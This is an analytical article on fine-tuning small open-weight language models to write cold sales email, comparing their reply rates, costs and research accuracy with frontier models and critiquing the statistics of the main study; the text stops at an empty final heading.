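# Small fine-tuned language models and frontier models as writers of cold outreach: performance, model size and misuse

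## How is a small language model trained to write cold email?

Cold outreach is unsolicited email or messaging to people with no prior relationship to the sender, seeking a reply, a click or a meeting. Sales teams, recruiters, fundraisers, spammers and fraudsters all depend on it. Most recipients ignore it. Traditionally, a sender could either send everyone the same text at almost no cost or research each recipient and write by hand. Large language models, programs that write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another, weaken that trade-off because they can draft a different message for every name on a list. In agentic outreach, the model also researches each recipient, writes a sequence of messages and handles the replies.

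Frontier models, the most capable commercial models at a given date, run on their developers' servers. The sender pays for the text, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. A small model on the sender's own machine costs far less per message, and no outside company sees what it writes. Whether a small model can write cold email nearly as well as a frontier model therefore matters as much to people who worry about fraud as to people who sell software.

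### What senders measure

Senders usually report three rates: the share of recipients who open the message (open rate), the share who follow a link in it (click-through rate) and the share who write back (response rate). *Trained Miniatures* (Bhola, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025), a study from the sales-software company SuperAGI, treats opens as a sign of a good subject line and a reputable sender, and clicks and replies as signs that the content worked.

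Opens are the least reliable of these. Recipients decide whether to open a message before reading it, so the body of the email has little effect on opens. Ordinary email also has no dependable signal that someone has read a message, so senders embed a tiny remote image with a unique web address for each recipient. When the recipient's mail program fetches the image, the sender's server logs an open. Some programs block remote images, so messages that are read go uncounted. Others fetch images automatically, which records opens for messages nobody has read. Apple's Mail Privacy Protection, introduced in 2021, does this in the background. The size of these errors depends on which mail programs the recipients use.

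A click is normally deliberate, though corporate security scanners also follow links to check them. A reply is closest to what the sender wants, but a raw response rate counts requests to stop writing as successes, as well as out-of-office notices unless someone removes them.

### Size and hardware

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A 4B model has four billion parameters. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of these open-weight models.

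A model's size determines what hardware it needs, because an ordinary model uses nearly all its parameters for every token it writes. To run the model at a useful speed, the computer must hold those parameters in fast memory, normally on a graphics card. The memory needed in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter, so a 12B model takes 12 × 16 / 8 = 24 gigabytes (GB). Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, called quantisation, cuts that to 6 GB. A 4B model at 4 bits takes 2 GB.

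Real files are slightly larger, partly because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors for small blocks of weights. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) gives 6.6 GB for Google's 12B model and 2.6 GB for the 4B, and reports that the 12B runs on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB. The model also needs memory for the text it is reading and writing. According to the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, a 12B model at 4 bits takes an extra 0.8 GB for 4,000 tokens of text and 25.6 GB for 128,000. A cold email and a page of notes about its recipient fit easily into 4,000 tokens, so the extra memory needed is at the low end of this range.

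### The training recipe

An open-weight model can write a passable email as downloaded. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task, pushes it towards the kind of email the sender wants. Developers who lack enough good examples can have a larger model write them.

The process starts with a set of briefs, each describing a product, a recipient and any instructions about tone or length. A teacher model, often a frontier model, writes an email for each brief. Reviewers then correct or discard emails that are clumsy, irrelevant or wrong. Software can do part of this sorting, for instance a reward model, which is trained to predict how well a text will perform. Sorting matters because the small model will imitate the emails that are kept. If the teacher invents a company award to flatter a recipient and nobody catches it, the small model can learn to invent awards too.

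What remains is a set of pairs, brief and email, and the small model learns from these by imitation. For each pair, the training program feeds in the brief and then the email one token at a time, recording the probability p that the small model gave to each token before seeing it. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is

loss = −Σ log p(token | brief, earlier tokens)

with the sum running over the tokens of the email. The program adjusts the parameters to bring this down, which makes the chosen email a more probable continuation of its brief. After a few passes through the pairs, the model writes emails of the same kind for briefs it has never met. Bhola and colleagues trained their models this way, on a set they describe as thousands of pairs.

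People often call this distillation, but the classical method of that name, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out in 2015, copies more than the text. At every position a model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "I'll keep this" the teacher gives "short" 60 per cent, "brief" 30 per cent and everything else the remaining 10. Classical distillation trains the small model to reproduce the whole distribution:

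loss = −Σ Σ q(v) log p(v)

Here q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the outer sum runs over positions in the text. Imitation from text is the special case in which q is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. If the teacher wrote "short", that example does not show the student that "brief" was also a good choice.

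Google used the classical method to make its 4-bit Gemma 3 models, training them for about 5,000 steps with the uncompressed model's probabilities as targets, according to Yvinec and Culliton. Google could do this because it had both models. A company that rents a frontier model generally receives only the finished text, without the full table of probabilities, so it has to train the small model to imitate that text. Bhola and colleagues acknowledge that the small model then picks up the structure and vocabulary of a good email without the reasoning that may have gone into it. This may matter little in a genre as short and formulaic as the cold email. I expect it to hurt most where the right message depends on working something out about the recipient.

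The number of examples needed for fine-tuning depends on the task. In *When to Fine-Tune*, Andrew Ng reports good results in some applications with 100 or fewer. Two of the uses he recommends fit cold email closely: matching a style that is hard to describe in instructions, and moving a high-volume job from a large model to a cheaper one. He also guesses that about three-quarters of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results from better prompts or simple agentic workflows. A fair test of a fine-tuned small model therefore needs to compare it with the same model given a careful prompt and no fine-tuning.

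### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter and takes far more memory than running the finished model. For each parameter, the training program stores the parameter itself, a gradient (how the loss changes as that parameter changes) and, with the widely used Adam optimiser, two running averages of past gradients. At two bytes per value, this takes eight bytes per parameter, or 56 GB for a 7B model, not counting the memory needed to process the text. Many set-ups store the averages at four bytes each, which takes more memory. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024), which describes an email assistant built for ordinary hardware, puts the requirement for a 7B model at more than 60 GB.

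Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. A model's parameters sit mainly in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W0 and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072, or 0.8 per cent. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Most implementations multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor. After training, the developer can add the result to W0 and run the model like any other. However, a rank-16 correction can act in at most 16 independent directions, while a full update could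 use 4,096.

For a square weight matrix of width d, the share of parameters trained with LoRA at rank r is 2r/d, so at a given rank the share is larger in narrower models. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the share across all of Google's Gemma 4 E4B is 0.32 per cent at rank 8 and 2.51 per cent at rank 64.

With LoRA, the frozen weights still take up memory (14 GB for a 7B model at 16 bits), but gradients and running averages are stored only for the small added matrices. Quantising the frozen weights to 4 bits saves most of the 14 GB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rules of thumb for a 70B model that follow the same arithmetic.

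| Model | Full fine-tuning | Small adapter, 16-bit weights | Small adapter, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (Nicolicioiu and colleagues) | over 60 GB | under 24 GB | under 15 GB |
| 70B (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*) | over 560 GB | 145 GB | not given |

The first column requires data-centre hardware. A keen gamer might own a 24 GB card, and free online services have offered cards with about 15 GB.

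LoRA saves less computation than memory, and researchers disagree about whether it saves any computation. Full fine-tuning of an N by N matrix takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back, and N² to compute the matrix's gradient. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its thin matrices. For the 4096-wide example at rank 16, LoRA needs 67 per cent of the full computation, in line with the two-thirds that Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* derived in September 2025. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds computation during training, most noticeably on a single graphics card. Both accounts agree that it saves memory, which determines whether the job fits on a given machine.

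### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, was for some time the standard reference on how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning in quality. It compares models tuned on programming and mathematics, with either about 100,000 prompt-and-answer pairs or some 20 billion tokens of raw text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning. A rank of 256 closed the gap only for models tuned on the prompt-and-answer pairs.

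Thinking Machines Lab tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) separately in every condition. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did and ended at the same loss. To achieve this, the developer must apply LoRA to all the model's layers, especially the MLP layers, which contain most of the parameters, and the adapter must have enough capacity for the information in the data. Many earlier users had adapted only the attention layers, which did worse even with an equal number of trained parameters. In some settings, LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when each adjustment averaged over a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help.

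A LoRA adapter's capacity should not limit how well it learns to write cold email. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random tokens, which contain no pattern to exploit, and found that they store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. As a rough estimate, memorising 5,000 emails of 200 tokens each would take a million bits, at the rate of about one bit per token that Thinking Machines Lab gives as typical. Learning their general style should take less. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, enough to store 6 million bits at the low end of the measured range, and a rank-16 adapter has sixteen times as many parameters.

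A badly chosen learning rate can distort a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher, so using one rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. Even the tenfold rule can mislead. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) followed it when training 400M models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 percentage points. After a search for each method's best rate on one of the models, LoRA was 0.4 points ahead and the two were statistically equivalent. The starting rate had lowered LoRA's score on the validation data by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. This was a classification task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to writing, but the result is a reason to doubt small gaps between the methods in studies that did not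 search for the best rates.

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for plain LoRA and nine variants, on models from 0.6B to 13B, the best scores were within 1 to 2 per cent of each other.

Even when both methods are carefully tuned, full fine-tuning and LoRA perform differently depending on the task. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched over learning rates and LoRA ranks on three models of 1B to 3B parameters. Full fine-tuning beat every LoRA rank by at least 4 points on learning altered facts. The best LoRA setting won by 2 to 4 points on medical exam questions, and the two methods came within a point of each other on turning requests into database queries. Cold email seems closer to the database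 task than to learning altered facts, since the brief supplies the facts about the recipient and training teaches the form. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes a similar distinction, recommending LoRA for a new style or format and full fine-tuning for a deep change in knowledge. Applying these results to cold email is still an argument by analogy, because the comparisons used tasks such as mathematics, code and classification, and none tested persuading a stranger.

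### Panza, an email assistant on ordinary hardware

Panza is an early example of a system trained specifically to write email. Nicolicioiu and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes in its user's own style without sending private mail to an outside company. They had real emails but no matching instructions, so they used a model to read each email and write an instruction that might have produced it. They then fine-tuned models such as Llama 3 8B on the resulting pairs, usually in under an hour. On a MacBook with 18 GB of memory, the finished assistant took about six seconds per email.

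Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting. An untuned Llama 3 8B wrote coherent messages but mostly missed the user's style, even with similar past emails in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) did the same when the researchers gave it the whole email history of each of two users. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, while RoSA, a related method that also trains a sparse set of individual weights, matched it. The learning rate may explain part of LoRA's deficit, since the researchers chose the same rate for all the methods after a limited search.

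The models needed very little training data. With 25 emails they reached about 90 per cent of their best score for word overlap with the user's real emails, and with 75 to 100 they essentially matched it, although similarity in style took more emails to level off. Compressing the tuned model to fit on a small graphics card can remove most of the benefit of tuning, depending on the method. In a test on one user's mail, a common 4-bit method cut the overlap score from 0.265 to 0.084, whereas a method adapted to the tuned weights kept it at 0.251.

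The researchers also told acquaintances of the users that a computer had written some of the messages, and asked them to pick out suspicious ones. The acquaintances suspected 6 of 25 genuine emails, 16 of 25 from untuned Llama, 7 of 25 from models tuned on most of a user's mail and 8 of 25 from models tuned on just 75 emails. Five of the seven suspected emails from the models tuned on most of a user's mail came from a single user, so results varied widely between users. With 25 messages in each group, a gap of one or two is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between the tuned and untuned models is harder to attribute to chance. The test measured how well a model passes for someone the reader already knows, which is different from getting a stranger to reply.

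## How close did small fine-tuned models come to frontier models?

Bhola and colleagues sent messages to sales prospects and counted the replies, which the Panza study did not do. They use the term "trained miniatures" for small models tuned to do one commercial job. Their data came from SuperAGI's own sales platform, where customers describe what they sell, the problems it solves and what the software should find out about each prospect. Customers also write their own campaign instructions. The data set is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the study.

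The researchers used four frontier models as teachers: OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet (both 2025). They trained eight open-weight models of 1B to 12B parameters on the teacher outputs that human reviewers approved. They tuned each small model twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and compared the resulting sixteen models with the four teachers in A/B tests, live trials in which different recipients get messages from different models.

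The small models are compared with their teachers, so the results show how much of a frontier model's performance a small model can reproduce. It is unclear how much of that performance comes from the tuning, because the researchers report no results for the small models before tuning.

### Replies to a single email

In the table below, the first figure for each small model is for LoRA and the second for full fine-tuning.

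| Model | Click-through rate (%) | Open rate (%) | Response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.5 | 35.2 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 34.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 33.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1 | 32.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 / 3.4 | 28.8 / 31.2 | 5.9 / 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 / 3.2 | 27.5 / 30.6 | 5.1 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9 / 3.1 | 27.2 / 30.3 | 4.9 / 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 / 3.2 | 28.9 / 30.4 | 5.2 / 5.5 |
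| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.8 / 3.0 | 26.6 / 29.7 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.6 / 2.8 | 26.1 / 29.3 | 4.3 / 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.7 / 2.9 | 26.8 / 29.0 | 4.2 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.5 / 2.7 | 26.4 / 29.5 | 3.9 / 4.4 |

The fully tuned 12B model had a reply rate of 6.1 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the frontier models. Both versions of the 12B model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 4B models reached 4.9 to 5.6 per cent, and the models under 2B reached 3.9 to 5.1 per cent. The researchers give no margins of error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

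The 12B model may have beaten two of its four teachers because it apparently learned from the approved emails of all four. A model that imitates several writers can end up near their average, and so above the weaker ones. The four teachers' average response rate is 5.95 per cent, which falls between the model's two scores. The reviewers may also have raised the average quality of the emails the model learned from by rejecting the worst ones.

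Emails from the small tuned models were opened less often. The highest open rate for any tuned model was 31.2 per cent, below the lowest for any frontier model, 32.8 per cent. Since the body of an email has little effect on whether it is opened, the weakness probably lies in the subject lines, or in something unrelated to the writing, such as the reputation of the sending address. Dividing replies by recorded opens gives a rough measure of how well the body worked. The fully tuned 12B model got 19.6 replies per hundred opens, and Claude 4 Sonnet got 18.5. Recorded opens are too unreliable to show that the small model wrote the better email, but there is no sign here that the body of its emails was weaker.

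### Running a whole campaign

In the second test, which covered agentic outreach, each model ran a sequence of emails and LinkedIn messages that averaged four steps. For each lead (a prospective customer), the model researched the market and stored its notes in a memory alongside the campaign instructions. The memory also held earlier messages and any replies, which the model used to write follow-ups. The published figures are averages over 2,000 leads in ten campaigns.

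| Model | Cost per lead | Response rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | $0.2007 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | $0.1106 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | $0.1383 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0.2007 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $0.0071 | 6.0 / 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $0.0035 | 5.6 / 6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $0.0029 | 5.7 / 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | $0.0012 | 4.8 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | $0.0012 | 2.5 / 3.2 |

At these prices, a campaign to 10,000 leads would cost $2,007 with Claude 4 Sonnet, $71 with the 12B model and $35 with the 4B. The fully tuned 12B model again outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it led GPT-4o by only two replies per 2,000 leads. The fully tuned 4B model tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 1/57 of the cost.

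The frontier models gained more from the agentic set-up than most of the small models did. All four had response rates 0.7 points higher than with single emails, while most of the small models gained between 0.4 and 0.6 points. As a result, the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and the fully tuned 12B model widened from 0.4 points to 0.7. The LoRA version of the 12B model gained only 0.1 points, which put it behind all four frontier models. Llama 3.2 1B lost more than a point under both tuning methods.

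One possible explanation is that running a campaign takes more skills than writing an email. The model has to do research, decide which findings matter and keep a conversation consistent over several messages. It learns little of this by imitating finished emails. However, the campaigns also gave each lead several chances to reply, so the figures cannot separate the benefit of research from the benefit of follow-up messages.

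### What LoRA lost

In this study, full fine-tuning beat LoRA for all eight models on opens, clicks and replies, in both the single-email test and the campaigns. Research on LoRA in other tasks had suggested that it should do about as well as full fine-tuning at learning the form of a cold email.

Bhola and colleagues say the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is typically less than 0.2 to 0.3 points across the metrics. Their single-email results support that only for clicks. The average gap over the eight pairs is just under 0.2 points for clicks, about 0.5 for replies and 2.7 for opens, and the campaign averages are nearly the same. LoRA's average response rate was 4.75 per cent, against 5.2 for full fine-tuning, so a sender who chose LoRA would lose about one reply in eleven.

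Emails from the LoRA model received about 9 per cent fewer opens and about 9 per cent fewer replies than those from the fully fine-tuned model, so both methods produced about 17.4 replies per hundred recorded opens. If the open counts are roughly right, the whole difference arose before anyone had read the email. Subject lines could account for this, though it would be strange for LoRA to learn the body of an email as well as full fine-tuning does but the subject line less well. Differences in the sending accounts or recipient lists would produce the same pattern.

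The training settings leave other explanations open. The researchers used rank 16 for models up to 3B and rank 32 for the larger ones, which should be enough capacity for a few thousand emails. Their LoRA learning rate was 4 to 20 times the rates they used for full fine-tuning, a range that includes the tenfold ratio Thinking Machines Lab recommends. But they used the same LoRA rate for every model, and they do not list which layers the adapters covered. Adapters on the attention layers alone would have put LoRA at a disadvantage.

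Bhola and colleagues report that full fine-tuning needed 80 to 160 GB of memory and took 10 to 50 times as much computing time and resources as LoRA. Differences in the amount of computation explain very little of that gap, since LoRA saves only about a third by the most favourable estimate. The memory-saving techniques that full fine-tuning needed, such as very small batches and recomputing intermediate results, probably slowed it down further.

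The finished models cost the same to run whichever way they were tuned, so a sender pays for full fine-tuning once and, on these figures, gets about five more replies per thousand recipients for as long as the model is in use. A business that sends in bulk may do better to fully fine-tune a 4B model than to use LoRA on a 12B model, because the 4B model had a response rate of 6.1 per cent in campaigns, compared with 6.0 per cent for the 12B model, and cost half as much to run.

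### Researching the recipient

The small models fell further behind on the study's other task, looking up information on the web and summarising it for use in a campaign. The models used a headless browser, a web browser that software controls without a screen.

A program scored factual accuracy by comparing the names, dates and numbers in each summary with the pages the model had visited. The score is the share of checkable claims that those pages supported. Three people also rated each summary for relevance to the research goals and scored its completeness against a checklist of topics such as the company's background, competitors and finances.

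| Model | Factual accuracy (%) | Relevance (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 / 86 | 85 / 88 | 82 / 85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79 / 83 | 82 / 85 | 78 / 82 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 75 / 79 | 77 / 81 | 74 / 78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72 / 76 | 75 / 78 | 71 / 75 |

No tuned model matched even the weakest frontier model on any of these measures, or on two automatic measures of how closely a summary resembled a reference text. LoRA also trailed full fine-tuning by more here. Its factual accuracy was nearly 4 points lower on average, so the 12B model with LoRA scored the same as the 4B model with full fine-tuning.

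Bhola and colleagues say the fully tuned 12B model reached about 96 per cent of the baseline. The gap looks larger in the error rates. Claude 4 Sonnet got 8 per cent of its checkable claims wrong, compared with 14 per cent for the best 12B model and 28 per cent for the weakest 1B model.

These errors matter because personalised email depends on details about the recipient. If an email uses three facts from the research notes and errors are independent, all three would be right 78 per cent of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet, 64 per cent with the best 12B model and 37 per cent with the weakest 1B. Real errors probably cluster on people and companies with little written about them, which would raise these figures somewhat. Even so, a sender who relied on the 12B model for research could expect mistakes in a substantial share of emails. A false detail, such as congratulations on a promotion the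 recipient never had, is worse than no detail because it shows them that nobody looked them up.

The accuracy score may also miss some of the mistakes recipients would notice most. It measures whether a summary agrees with the pages the model read, so a model that found someone else with the same name and summarised that person's career faithfully would score well.

Yet the campaigns show no simple link between research errors and lost replies. Llama 3.2 1B with full fine-tuning and Gemma 3 1B with LoRA had similar accuracy scores, at 76 and 75 per cent, but Llama drew far fewer replies in campaigns than with single emails, while Gemma drew more. Presumably some false details never reach the email, and some recipients overlook the ones that do. Some replies may also be complaints about a mistake.

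Senders may not need many personal details. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing exercise at a professional services firm. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail can arouse suspicion. If that also holds for sales email, a small model could write effective messages from a few safe facts about the recipient's company. A sender could also pay for a frontier model only to do the research and use the small model to write the messages.

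### Newer comparisons

All four frontier models in the study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Small open-weight models have also improved, so the gap today could be wider or narrower than the one Bhola and colleagues measured. The newer comparisons of sales models cover newsletters, workplace email and live chat, and none repeats the cold-email test with current models.

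The closest independent evidence comes from Wine Access, an online wine retailer in the United States. Jean-Pierre Dubé of the University of Chicago and his doctoral student Ariel Xu ran three randomised trials on its newsletter. The newsletter goes to about 27,500 subscribers twice a day and promotes one wine at a time. Dubé (2025) recounts in *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI* that ChatGPT wrote terrible copy for it in December 2023, with clichés, bad grammar and invented facts. The researchers therefore tuned their own model, which he identifies as Orca/Mistral, on five years of the retailer's best-selling newsletters and on synthetic ones from GPT-4. Mistral's best-known open-weight model at the time had 7 billion parameters.

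The first trial, in January 2024, assigned 9,000 subscribers to newsletters from the tuned model and 9,000 to newsletters from the retailer's three professional writers. The researchers found no statistically detectable difference in purchases or profit. Projected over a year, the model's newsletters would bring in $7.3 million and the writers' $7.5 million. In a second trial that autumn, the tuned model trailed the writers by $254,000 a year. For the third, in February and March 2025, the researchers replaced the tuned model with Anthropic's Claude, using a simple prompt, and Claude led the writers by $278,000. Chicago Booth's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes Claude's lead as significant, with projected profits of about $5.5 million on the wines it promoted against $5 million for the writers.

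Claude did about $530,000 a year better against the same writing team than the tuned model had done in the autumn, a difference of roughly 7 per cent of the writers' total in the first trial. The comparison is weak because the two models never competed in the same trial, so the season, the choice of wines or chance could explain the difference. Claude was also more than a year newer than the Mistral model. Still, in little over a year, prompting a frontier model had gone from useless to better than professional copywriters, which removed most of the retailer's original reason for tuning.

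The trials tested only the writing. The retailer gave the model the facts about each wine, and the registered plan for the third trial, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (Dubé and Xu, 2025), assigned an independent fact-checker to every group, so any tendency to invent details would have done little harm to a model's results. The readers had signed up for the newsletter, and many had bought wine from the retailer before, so they were a much friendlier audience than the recipients of cold email.

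The Utrecht thesis found no significant difference in results between emails from GPT-4o and those from GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller, cheaper version. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task. The study could have missed a modest difference, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

Other recent work measures selling in conversation, where a model can ask questions and respond to objections. In *SmartSalesBench* (Teja and Reddy, 2026), models tried to sell smartphones to simulated buyers who resisted. Of the four models, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, had the highest rate of closed sales, at 70.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, which is twice as large, closed fewer sales but gave steadier results.

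The largest live comparison is Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026). He tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on conversations between buyers and sellers, and tested it as a chat assistant on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Visitors had no earlier contact with the assistant but had chosen to come to the site. Software assigned them at random to the tuned model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or one of the other groups. Both assistants had the same interface, product data and safety filters. Among visitors who wrote to the assistant, the tuned model's rate of purchases, bookings and sales leads was 21.6 per cent higher than GPT-5.2's (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.3). Tannenbaum runs the company that sells the tuned model, and he reports no study registration or independent statistical review.

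Tannenbaum also tested the model before tuning, which Bhola and colleagues did not do. He used SalesLLM, a benchmark from *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) in which a second language model plays the customer. Untuned, Qwen3-32B scored 5.73 out of 10, against 6.21 for the best frontier model. Training it to imitate sellers raised its score to 6.51, and then training it to prefer replies that had moved a sale forward raised it to 7.01. These scores depend heavily on the simulated customer. Tannenbaum notes that models' scores with two simulated customers correlate at only 0.24. The live trial is therefore stronger evidence that the tuned model sells better, but it had no untuned group, so only the simulation provides evidence that tuning made the difference.

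Tannenbaum's model had nearly three times as many parameters as the largest one in the SuperAGI study, and its first training stage used 1.65 million examples, where Bhola and colleagues used thousands. The source of the examples may matter more than the number. A small model trained to copy a frontier model's emails is unlikely to learn anything about selling that the frontier model has not already learned. If it is trained on records of real sales conversations labeled with their outcomes, it can learn which approaches led people to buy.

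## How far can these results be trusted?

Of these studies, only the SuperAGI study used cold sales email, so the case for using small models to write it depends heavily on how carefully the researchers worked. They left out two comparisons, which limits what the results can show even if the figures are accurate.

### Missing comparisons

The missing results for untuned models matter because at least six of the eight small models that Bhola and colleagues chose had already been trained to follow instructions, and could have written a usable email from the same brief without further tuning. The study therefore doesn't establish how much tuning helped. Tuning achieved almost nothing if the untuned 12B model would have had a response rate of 6 per cent, but it doubled the replies if that rate would have been 3 per cent.

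The researchers also sent no human-written email or stock template for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the writing mattered. Some recipients reply because they happen to need the product, and would answer almost any message about it. In the single-email test, the fully tuned 12B model drew 94 per cent as many replies as Claude 4 Sonnet (6.1 per cent against 6.5). If a template had drawn 4 per cent, Claude's gain over it would have been 2.5 points and the small model's 2.1, or 84 per cent of Claude's. If the template had drawn 5.5 per cent, the small model's gain would have been only 60 per cent of Claude's.

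### Sampling error

The researchers do not say whether each model had 2,000 leads in the campaign test or all twenty models shared them. On the generous reading, each model had 2,000. For two response rates p1 and p2, each measured on n recipients, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / n]

Claude 4 Sonnet had a reply rate of 7.2 per cent and the fully tuned 12B model had 6.5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.8 points on the difference. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so Claude's lead is 0.7 points, plus or minus 1.6. The true lead could be as large as 2.3 points, nearly a third of Claude's reply rate, or the small model could be ahead by 0.9 points.

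The table below applies the same formula to other pairs. The last column gives the number of recipients per model that a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

| Campaign response rates compared | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) | Recipients needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (full) over GPT-4o | 0.1 | ±1.5 | 950,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B, full over LoRA | 0.5 | ±1.5 | 37,000 |
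| Claude 4 Sonnet over Gemma 3 12B (full) | 0.7 | ±1.6 | 20,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet over Gemma 3 4B (full) | 1.1 | ±1.5 | 8,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet over Gemma 3 1B (full) | 1.9 | ±1.5 | 2,500 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet over Llama 3.2 1B (full) | 4.0 | ±1.4 | 500 |

Only the two comparisons with 1B models exceed the margin. Even that test is lenient, because twenty models make 190 pairs, and nine or ten would exceed the margin by chance if all the models were equally good.

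If the twenty models split the 2,000 leads equally, each had about 100, and the margin of error on Claude's advantage over the 12B model grows to 7 points, about as large as the response rates. An equal split seems unlikely, because 100 recipients can only produce whole percentages and the researchers report figures such as 7.2%. They give no sample size for the single-email test, so nobody can calculate its margin of error.

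These calculations treat every recipient as independent. But recipients in one campaign hear about the same product and often work in the same industry, so their replies tend to rise and fall together. Results can also differ greatly between campaigns. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 simulated phishing campaigns at six institutions. The median click rate was 16.7 per cent, and the middle half of the campaigns ranged from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. The sender matters too. *Design and Performance of an Email-Based Patient Recruitment Campaign in Primary Care* reports that patients' commitment to an emailed research survey varied greatly between the clinics that invited them.

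If response rates vary between sales campaigns with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each model ran its own ten campaigns of 200 leads, the margin of error on Claude's advantage grows from 1.6 points to about 2.3 with the same number of recipients. Using every model in every campaign would avoid most of this increase, because an unappealing product would lower every model's response rate. Bhola and colleagues call their trials A/B tests, which normally implies random assignment, but they do not explain how they divided the leads.

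### Unusually regular figures

The campaign results are more regular than samples of this size should produce. All four frontier models had response rates exactly 0.7 points higher in the campaign than in the single-email test, and click-through rates exactly 0.5 points higher. Three of the four had open rates exactly 3.3 points higher. Among the small models, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by exactly 0.5 points on replies in six of eight cases.

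With 2,000 leads per model, the standard error of a single response rate near 6.65 per cent is 0.56 points. Even if the agentic set-up helped all four frontier models equally and the single-email figures contained no error, all four gains would round to the same tenth of a point less than once in 5,000 trials. Such agreement would be unremarkable only with roughly a quarter of a million leads per model.

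The researchers may have smoothed or adjusted the figures, but they do not mention doing so. If the figures are not raw counts, the margins above do not strictly apply. The campaigns also provide only weak independent confirmation of the single-email test, because one set of results looks much like the other with a constant added.

### What opens, clicks and replies count

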